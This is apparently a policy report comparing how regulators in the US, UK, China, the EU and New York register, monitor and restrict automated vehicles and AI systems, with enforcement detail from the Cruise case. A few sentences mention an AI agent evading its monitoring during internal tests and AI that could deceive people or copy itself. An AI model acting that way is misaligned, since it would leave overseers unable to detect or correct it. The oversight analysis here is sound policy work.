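| October 2023 | California DMV | Unsafe driving and misrepresentation | Suspension of both driverless permits |
| June 2024 | CPUC | Withholding information for 15 days | $112,500 fine |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Two incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million penalty and two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | A false record in a federal investigation | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement |

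The fines came to about $2.1 million. The CPUC fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days (Claims Journal, 2024), after Cruise first offered $75,000. NHTSA's penalty was also close to the maximum by one plausible calculation. If each of the two incomplete reports counts as a violation for every day until Cruise corrected it on 3 November, the total is 54 days, or about $1.5 million at the current maximum daily rate. Daily fines of this size are a weak deterrent for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its driverless permits was a far more serious threat to Cruise.

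NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement that imposed the $1.5 million penalty, also required Cruise to report every 90 days on its mileage and number of vehicles in each postal district, its software updates and its cars' known traffic violations. Cruise had to state which safety measurements would lead it to expand or shrink its operations. NHTSA obtained the mileage missing from its ordinary crash data, but only from one company and after a violation. An authority could ask every company for these figures from the start. The settlement left NHTSA's separate investigation of the driving system open.

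The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the US Attorney's Office in San Francisco credited Cruise with publishing its internal findings, sharing documents it could have withheld and parting with the employees it held responsible.

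Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that Cruise resumed vehicle testing in Arizona. Its robotaxi service never recovered, and in December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The suspension probably contributed to the decision, since it had kept Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads for more than a year while Waymo continued to operate.

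### Narrower restrictions in California

The DMV adopted an update to its rules on 28 April 2026. A briefing paper for the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls it the most significant update since 2018. The department can now limit a company's fleet size, operating area, speed or permitted weather when public safety requires it. For example, after a series of crashes in fog, it could ban the company's cars from driving in fog but still allow them in clear weather.

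Such limits work best when a fault appears only in certain conditions. They would have been less suitable for the Cruise crash. The car dragged the woman at 7 miles an hour, so a lower speed limit wouldn't have prevented the dragging. A smaller fleet would have made a repeat less likely without correcting the fault. Narrower limits also don't solve the problem of a dishonest company, because the department needs reliable reports to know whether the limits are working.

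The new rules therefore also require companies to report system failures, hard braking, immobilised cars and miles travelled, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Unlike the federal order, the rules cover near misses and distance driven. Police can issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when a driverless car commits a moving violation, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The provisions on emergency response took effect on 1 July 2026. Robotaxi companies must still meet the CPUC's separate rules, which the update didn't change.

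### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* builds graded measures into the authorisation of self-driving vehicles. The government can authorise individual vehicles or every vehicle of a described type. For each authorisation, a company called the "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the legal requirements. The law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the example of a car that may drive itself only on motorways in daylight.

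If something goes wrong, the government can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Under the ordinary procedure in the Act's first schedule, it must first tell the company what it intends and why, and consider the company's reply. The company can then appeal to a tribunal, for example on the grounds that an alleged traffic violation never happened or that the decision was unreasonable. California, by contrast, suspended Cruise before offering a hearing. Suspending first protects the public sooner but gives the company less protection from a mistaken decision.

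The British authorisation scheme isn't operating yet. The government plans to implement the Act in 2027, according to its page on the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. The part of the Act that allows permits for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, but Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* notes that the section on civil penalties for breaking the permit rules did not.

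### From a fleet of cars to an AI model

Several of these measures have close equivalents for AI. An authority could cap the number of customers or of agents running at once, as California can cap the size of a fleet. It could restrict a model to certain industries, or forbid it to act online without supervision, as Britain can restrict a car to motorways. The 30-second rule is also worth copying. A developer could be required to report an incident if its AI agent was active shortly beforehand, even if a person had taken over by the time the incident occurred.

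The suspension would be harder to copy for AI models. Cruise developed the software and ran the cars, and the cars were on California's roads, so one order stopped all its driverless service in the state. An order to an AI developer can't stop people from running copies of a model they have already downloaded, and it might not stop other companies that run the model, some of which may be outside the authority's jurisdiction. Suspending a widely used model could also disrupt thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong, whereas most robotaxi passengers can travel another way.

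An authority for AI would also depend more on the company's honesty than the DMV did. A car crash happens in public, usually with witnesses, and the DMV found out about the dragging from another agency. When an AI agent does something harmful, the only evidence may be in the developer's logs. Dan Luu, who published a condensed version of the Quinn Emanuel report, considers Cruise's conduct normal for the technology industry and probably more open than most large technology companies' conduct. That is one person's opinion, but AI developers come from the same industry, and few of them have experience reporting to a safety regulator.

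## China: filing algorithms and generative AI services with the state

In March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, opened a national register where companies must file algorithms. It later added a stricter filing for generative AI services. In both systems, the duty to file depends on whether a service could influence the public, not on how much computing power was used to train it, so the lists include many services far less capable than frontier systems.

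### The algorithm filing

The first system covers software that determines what people see or do online. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), an English translation of the rules, lists algorithms that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter searches or dispatch work, such as food deliveries. A company must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. The rules define neither criterion, which gives officials wide discretion.

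The company must file within ten working days after launch, giving its name, the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text it proposes to publish. If the documents are complete, the regulator must accept the filing within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the entry. On paper this is registration rather than licensing, because officials check only whether the documents are complete at this stage. The company must also carry out a security assessment, and officials can conduct their own and set a deadline for corrections.

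Ordinary users can look up algorithm filings on a public website, according to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022). According to Digital Policy Alert, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a list of 30 algorithms in August 2022, from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

### The generative AI filing

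The second system covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Its rules, available in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect in August 2023 and exempt anyone who develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public.

For services that could influence public opinion, the text mentions only a security assessment and the algorithm filing of 2022. In practice, regulators also require a separate filing for generative AI. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" requirement, under which a company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office. Companies normally complete the service filing before launch. Officials review the substance of the assessment and can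 refuse the filing, so it works much like a licence.

A company whose product only calls a filed model over the internet has a lighter duty. It must register with the local office and display the model's name and number in its product. Officials therefore examine each model only once, and if a model proves faulty, they can trace the products built on it.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 applications had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The national list had 64 services at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later, Cui (2025) reported in China Daily. It reached 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

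### One chatbot's route to a filing number

A company in China that has trained a chatbot assesses it against a national standard that took effect in November 2025, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

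The company first samples its sources of training data and rejects any in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It compiles at least 10,000 keywords for detecting forbidden content and updates them weekly. It then tests the model with three sets of questions, which it updates monthly:

| Type of question | Minimum number in the set | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
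| Questions that may draw out risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

The 90 percent mark applies to the model's raw output, so the company can't pass by adding a filter that blocks bad answers.

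The company sends the provincial-level office in Beijing its assessment report, along with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, keywords and test questions. That office reviews the application before the national CAC makes the final decision. By February 2026, the average filing in Beijing took two months, after the city introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The CAC announces newly filed services every two months, and each chatbot must then display its filing number. The public list names the service and the company but omits the test results, so a customer can't tell whether a model scored 90 or 99 percent.

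Apple's AI features went through the same system. Apple presented them in June 2024, and the CAC announced the filing of the iPhone version in July 2026, though the filing process may not explain the whole delay. Apple will reportedly work with the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). In November 2026, AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence gets registered for iPad, Mac use in China* reported that Apple had also registered the features for iPads and Macs.

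### What the pass marks can hide

Each pass mark is an average across many risks, so a model can fail completely on one risk and still pass. The standard requires at least 50 questions about promoting terrorism or extremism, which is 2.5 percent of a set of 2,000. A model that gave harmful answers to all 50 and answered the rest well would score 97.5 percent on the full set. The refusal test has the same weakness, because only 20 questions out of 500 must cover that risk. A model that refused none of those 20 could still refuse 96 percent overall. A test for rare but very serious harms would need a separate pass mark for each harm.

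A company can also train its model to pass the test. The standard suggests using a set of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. The model may learn to handle those questions without becoming safer in general, unless officials also ask questions the company hasn't seen. CSET's introduction to the translation raises a further doubt about whether regulators can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

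### Logs, reports and updates after filing

Companies must preserve network records and give inspectors technical help and data. China's Cybersecurity Law requires them to keep network logs for at least six months, the same period for which American trucking companies keep drivers' records. For models that run on a phone or other device, the standard also calls for safety logs, which the device can upload when it is online or export locally. The standard doesn't require a constant feed to the government like the one from China's electric cars.

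A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must take action such as warning the user, limiting functions or ending access, keep the records and report the matter. The 2023 measures set no deadline in hours for either report. Cyberattacks fall under separate 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents, which apply to network operators generally.

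Companies must update an algorithm filing within 10 working days of a change in the filed information, and cancel it within 20 working days of closing the service. Under the national standard, a company must also repeat its own safety assessment after an important update to a model. Few such updates seem to reach the public list. Developers update their models often, but the CAC's notice for September and October 2026 recorded only one change to an existing filing, compared with 133 new generative AI filings.

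### Penalties and the 2026 campaign

Regulators cancel an algorithm filing if the company obtained it by hiding facts or submitting false documents. In serious cases they also suspend the service's information updates and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). The fine is trivial for a large company, so suspension is the greater threat. Under the generative AI measures, officials can warn a provider or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the violation is serious. They can also arrange for technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. Neither set of rules contains its own appeal procedure.

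Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) describes a marked increase in AI enforcement in late 2025. In the first phase of a national campaign in 2026, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly review, *人工智能月刊* (2026). The product total doesn't show how many products officials shut down and how many they ordered to change.

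At the end of June 2026, the two generative AI lists had 1,586 entries between them, according to figures in Sina's *国家网信办发布端侧生成式人工智能服务备案公告* (2026). Unless officials counted products differently in the campaign, most of the 14,000 products had no entry of their own, and a regulator that only read filings would have missed them.

Some cases rest on other laws. In 2025 Beijing officials punished a company for using AI in false advertising, which Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025) lists as the city's first case of its kind. False advertising is an offence whether or not the company has filed its model.

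### A registry that also controls content

Chinese regulators say the system protects users as well as public order, and some of the protections are substantial. The 2022 rules let people turn off personalised recommendations, bar platforms from using customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs are assigned by an algorithm.

But content control is central to the generative AI filing. Zou and Zhang, who study law and communication in Sydney and Beijing, say the 2023 measures focus particularly on the safety and security of information content. The first group of risks in the national standard includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. It also includes terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many other governments restrict.

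The tests include questions that a model should answer as well as ones it should refuse, and some of those it should answer are about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. It has to train the model to give answers that officials find acceptable.

The system also gives the state technical knowledge. On request, a provider must explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how its algorithms work. Officials who learn this from hundreds of companies can regulate AI better for any purpose, including safety.

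China's experience supports the fear that a government could use an AI registry to control speech. A government can use the same list, tests and power of suspension to suppress political criticism or to stop a model that helps people make weapons. But registration alone doesn't lead to censorship. American crash reporting for automated cars has no comparable effect, because it covers defined physical events. A law creating an AI registry can reduce the danger by listing specific harms, excluding political opinions and letting companies challenge a refusal in court. These protections depend on courts that can overrule the government.

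### How far catastrophic risk enters

None of the 31 risks in the national standard mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. Some broad categories could partly cover such dangers. For example, officials could treat instructions for making a nerve agent as a danger to other people's health. But a company can meet the minimum number of questions without asking about weapons.

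The national standard draws on AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, a February 2024 text that told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and to the possibility of AI helping with biological and chemical weapons. The text set no test for any of these, and the standard's main requirements don't repeat the passage.

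The filing's scope leaves a larger gap. The 2023 measures apply to public services, so a developer that uses a very capable model only inside the company doesn't have to file it. The measures also don't specify whether publishing a model's weights counts as providing a service. The reporting duty covers illegal content and illegal use, so a developer might not have to report an AI agent that evaded its monitoring during an internal test.

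Chinese policy has given more attention to these risks since 2025. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published that September, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, added a general clause on AI safety and development.

The new binding rules of 2026 mostly concern other harms. In April the CAC and four other departments issued measures on AI services that imitate human personalities, such as digital companions. Providers have safety duties from deployment until the service ends and may not give users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026).

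In July 2026 China's economic planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law. Regulators may not have to wait for that law before testing public models for dangerous capabilities, because they can revise the technical standard that contains the test questions and pass marks. Covering models that companies use only internally would require a change to the 2023 measures or a new law.

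## The European Union: a public database, required logs and powers to withdraw

China selects services for filing by their power to influence the public. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law amended in 2026, instead regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, explains. High-risk systems go into a mostly public database, and the European Commission keeps a separate list of the most capable models.

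### High-risk uses and highly capable models

An AI system can be high-risk either because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside certification, such as a lift or a medical device, or because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list regardless of how much computing power was used to train it.

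The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations of training compute, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but it still has to notify the Commission. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, though the Act doesn't specify what information the list should include about each one.

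A single company can have duties on both tracks. A developer that trains a frontier model and sells a hiring tool built on it must notify the Commission of the model and register the tool in the database.

### What the database contains

Before selling the hiring tool, the provider must register itself and the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. The required information, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, includes:

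- the provider's contact details and the system's trade name
- its purpose, the data it uses and, briefly, how it works
- the countries where it is available
- its status, such as on the market, no longer on the market or recalled
- details of any certificate from a notified body
- the instructions for use and the EU declaration of conformity

The provider writes the declaration itself and, for most uses in Annex III, assesses its own system without an outside certifier. An entry in the database therefore shows only that the provider says it complies with the law.

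Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system and summarise their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Private companies don't have to register their use, so a rejected job applicant could look up a hiring tool in the database but couldn't find out there whether a private employer had used it.

The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the public part of the database to be easy to search and machine-readable. Researchers could therefore count systems by purpose or country, but not calculate how often they fail, because the entries include neither incident reports nor the number of users.

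### Policing, migration and critical infrastructure

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities, mainly data protection authorities, can access. In these entries, providers leave out the description of the system's data and logic, any certificate, and the instructions for use. Police forces and border agencies leave out the summaries of their rights assessments and data protection assessments.

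Secrecy can stop suspects from learning how to evade a police tool. But someone the tool wrongly flags may not know it exists, and outside researchers can't look for patterns of error. The missing summaries are harder to justify, since only officials can read the secure section. *Annex II*, published by Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, marks the fields that don't apply to these systems.

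Providers of systems for critical infrastructure, such as those that control road traffic or the supply of water and electricity, register at national level instead. The Act doesn't require the national registers to be public.

### The dispute over Article 49(2)

A provider can decide that its system isn't high-risk even though its use appears in Annex III. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already finished. A tool that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but not if it profiles applicants. The provider doesn't need approval for this decision, but Article 49(2) requires it to register the system.

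On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting that duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to an authority on request. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators warned of an enforcement loophole. The EU's data protection authorities also opposed it, arguing that it would encourage providers to claim the exemption too readily.

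The case for keeping the registration requirement was stronger, because an authority can't ask for the reasoning behind an exemption if it doesn't know that the system exists. The Act also lets authorities check the database for misclassified systems and fine providers that misclassified them to avoid the rules. If a provider has judged its system correctly, registration adds paperwork for a product that poses little risk, but an entry takes little work.

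In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to keep the registration duty, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It left Article 49(2) unchanged but deleted from the registration form the summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and the list of countries where the system is available.

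The provider must still state which exemption it relies on, so the public will be able to see that a company claims its tool performs a narrow procedural task, but not its reasons for the claim. Without the list of countries, a national authority will also find it harder to identify the exempt systems on its own market. But for exempt policing and migration systems, the form has no field for stating which exemption applies.

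### When the rules apply

The 2026 regulation postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models released before August 2025 |
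| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Main rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The duty to register is in a different part of the Act, and the regulation didn't change its date. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, pointed out that companies might therefore have had to register from 2 August 2026, although the Commission doesn't plan to open the database until the second half of 2027. The more sensible reading is that nobody has to register a high-risk system before December 2027, since the rules that define one don't apply until then, but this isn't written in the regulation.

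The European Commission has put a trial version of the database online. Its front page, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, is labelled "POC", which usually stands for proof of concept, but already describes the site as the official database.

The database will also start with a large gap, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private employers without registering it. Many providers will eventually lose this exemption as they update their software, but it gives them a reason to describe an update as minor.

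### Logs that stay with the company

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify risks and significant changes to the system, and help monitor how it works in use. The Act sets a detailed minimum only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those systems' logs must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result. For the hiring tool, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

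Whoever controls the logs must keep them for at least six months, as in China, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The provider keeps the logs if the hiring tool runs on its computers, and the employer keeps them if it runs the tool itself. Six months may be too short for harm that takes time to notice. An applicant who learns of possible discrimination eight months after a rejection may find that the employer has already deleted the log.

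If an authority makes a reasoned request, a provider must give it access to the logs, but the Act doesn't require routine submissions like the quarterly data files from American power stations. This protects the privacy of applicants and other people whose data appear in the logs. It also means that the authority has no earlier copy to compare with the logs it is given, and Article 12 doesn't require the logs to be tamper-evident.

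Providers must also monitor their systems after sale by collecting and analysing performance data, including data from customers. Each provider's monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which the provider keeps and shows to authorities on request. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

The Act has no equivalent of Article 12 for general-purpose models. It therefore requires logging for a simple hiring tool but not for a frontier model, even one that works as an agent, unless someone builds the model into a high-risk system.

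### Serious incidents and their deadlines

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the whole Act, defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" matters because many systems only advise people. If a system wrongly ranks an emergency call as minor and the caller dies, the provider can't avoid reporting the death on the grounds that a human dispatcher made the final decision.

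The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than the deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73*. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets similar deadlines for models with systemic risk:

| Event | High-risk system | Model, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
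| Widespread infringement, roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

For high-risk systems, the reporting period starts when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Such a deadline for officials would have been useful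 in the United States, where the regulator was often slow to follow up crash reports on automated cars.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system, but the definition covers only events that have already caused harm. If the emergency system misranks a call and a dispatcher corrects the mistake, the provider doesn't have to report it, even if the same error could later kill someone. The reports also don't go into the public database.

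Under the AI Act, makers of AI medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights law, because the rules on medical devices already cover injuries. If a device failed to detect a patient's stroke, the maker would therefore normally report it through the device reporting system, and the authority for AI might not hear of it.

### What the code of practice asks of model developers

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, protect them against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that the draft guidance on high-risk systems doesn't address this separate reporting duty. The code of practice therefore provides most of the detail. OpenAI notified the EU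 about an AI agent incident in 2026.

A developer that signs the code writes a safety framework, which describes how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it also sends the AI Office a report with its test results and an explanation of why it considers the release acceptable. Independent evaluators should normally test the model too, but the developer can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if the developer can't find qualified evaluators. After an incident, the developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and sends a final report no more than 60 days later.

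The authority learns far more about a model from these documents than it will learn about a hiring tool from the database. The public sees only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. Signing is voluntary. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

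### How an authority takes a system off the market

Suppose the hiring tool systematically rejects older applicants. The Act first relies on the provider, which must immediately correct the system, withdraw it, disable it or recall it once it has reason to think that the system breaks the rules. It must also inform its customers. An employer that suspects such a risk must stop using the tool and tell the provider and the authority. If the provider doesn't solve the problem, the procedure continues as follows:

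1. The national authority investigates. If it finds a breach, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period of at most 15 working days.
2. If the provider doesn't comply, the authority takes provisional measures on its own market. It can restrict the system, ban it, withdraw it or recall it.
3. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object.
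4. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other member states must also restrict the system. If somebody does, the Commission decides within six months of the notification whether the measure was justified.

A restriction limits where or how the provider may offer the tool. Withdrawal and recall differ as they do for medical devices, but recalling software can mean disabling it. Disabling software that the provider runs on its own computers is far easier than removing an implant.

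The fourth step improves on the ASR hip case, in which Australia told other governments about a restriction that none of them had to copy. But it is slow, and the provider may be able to keep selling the tool in neighbouring countries until the process ends.

An authority can also act against a system that complies with every rule but still presents a risk. Failure to register a system in the database is itself a ground for action. If the provider doesn't correct the omission, the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn or recalled.

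Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving authorities false or misleading information. For a large company, the limit is whichever figure is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €100 million for misleading an authority, about 50 times what Cruise paid in total after the San Francisco crash.

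### The AI Office's powers over systems

If the same company, or group of companies, develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office rather than national authorities usually supervises the system. The AI Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise systems in some fields, including policing and critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office send their incident reports directly to it.

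The European Parliament and Council specified these powers in detail in 2026. The AI Office can demand access to a system and an explanation of how it works, appoint outside auditors, and order a company to preserve data. An early preservation order could save logs that would otherwise be deleted after six months. Officials can also enter and seal business premises, but only within the EU. If a developer's engineers and computers are in California, an inspection of its EU premises might find little, so the AI Office would depend more on remote inspections and written demands.

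The AI Office must give a company its preliminary findings before finding a breach. The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office may make binding, and can challenge a decision at the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Office must tell a country's national authority before restricting or withdrawing a system there. It publishes its decisions, including any penalties.

If a company ignores an order, the AI Office can impose a periodic penalty for each day of delay. The wording of the limit is unclear, but it most plausibly means 5 percent of average daily turnover. For the company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is about €1.4 million a day. A penalty that keeps growing is harder to treat as a business expense than a single fine.

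### The AI Office's powers over models

For the model itself, the Commission normally starts by requesting documents. Under *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, reproduced by Springlex, it can request the technical documentation that developers must already keep and anything else needed to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, or if a panel of scientific experts has warned of a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

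*Article 93* of the AI Act then lets the European Commission request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can make a developer's commitments binding here too. Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer that refuses access to a model or gives incorrect information.

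These powers are weaker than the AI Office's powers over systems. The daily penalties don't apply to models, so a developer with €10 billion in turnover might decide that keeping a profitable model on the market was worth a €300 million fine. The AI Office could try to act against the developer's own chatbot instead. But a general chatbot usually isn't high-risk, so the AI Office would have to find that the chatbot broke another rule, such as a prohibition or a transparency duty, or that it endangered health, safety or fundamental rights.

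The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. If customers can use a model only through the developer's computers, either measure could mean cutting off access from the EU. If the developer has published the weights, it can take down its own copy, but the Act doesn't say what else a recall would require.

The Act's rules for models also have a gap like the one in China's rules. The Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and its duties for models generally apply only if the developer offers the model in the EU. A developer that uses its most capable model only for its own research outside the EU may never have to notify the Commission.

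## New York, California and Illinois: registering the developer

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act includes a register of developers, while SB 53 relies on published documents and confidential reports. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and later replaced its text with a version closer to California's law, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

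### What a developer must file in New York

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law sets up the register. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. A large frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. California uses the same thresholds.

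Deploying a model means making it available to outsiders, so a Californian company that sells access to New Yorkers probably has to register too. The ban also covers developing and operating a model, so a large developer that trains or runs a frontier model in New York only for its own research has to register, although it might not have to file under the Chinese or EU rules.

The statement must include:

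- the developer's name and every other name under which it does business
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York
- its major owners
- three contacts, including one responsible for answering inquiries from the authorities

A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer only has to name those who own at least 50 percent of it, which may mean naming just a parent company.

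Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model changes or the information changes materially. Large developers also pay the cost of administering the Act, which the Department of Financial Services divides among them in "pro rata shares". The Act does not specify what the shares are proportional to.

If a developer fails to file a statement or to correct false information, New York can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, and collect any unpaid share of the costs. The penalty for a full year without a statement would be $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The federal agency that collects crash reports on automated cars can fine a company almost 28 times as much per day. New York's attorney general may be able to seek more, because another section of the Act allows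 penalties of up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document. A state spokesperson declined to give details of how New York would act against companies that don't register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### The office that runs the register

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The unit was still hiring at the time.

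DIGIT is almost as new. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, only on 21 September (Spangler, 2026: *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman had been head of compliance at an AI security company. A research centre at the state university in Binghamton, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks and independently evaluate advanced AI systems.

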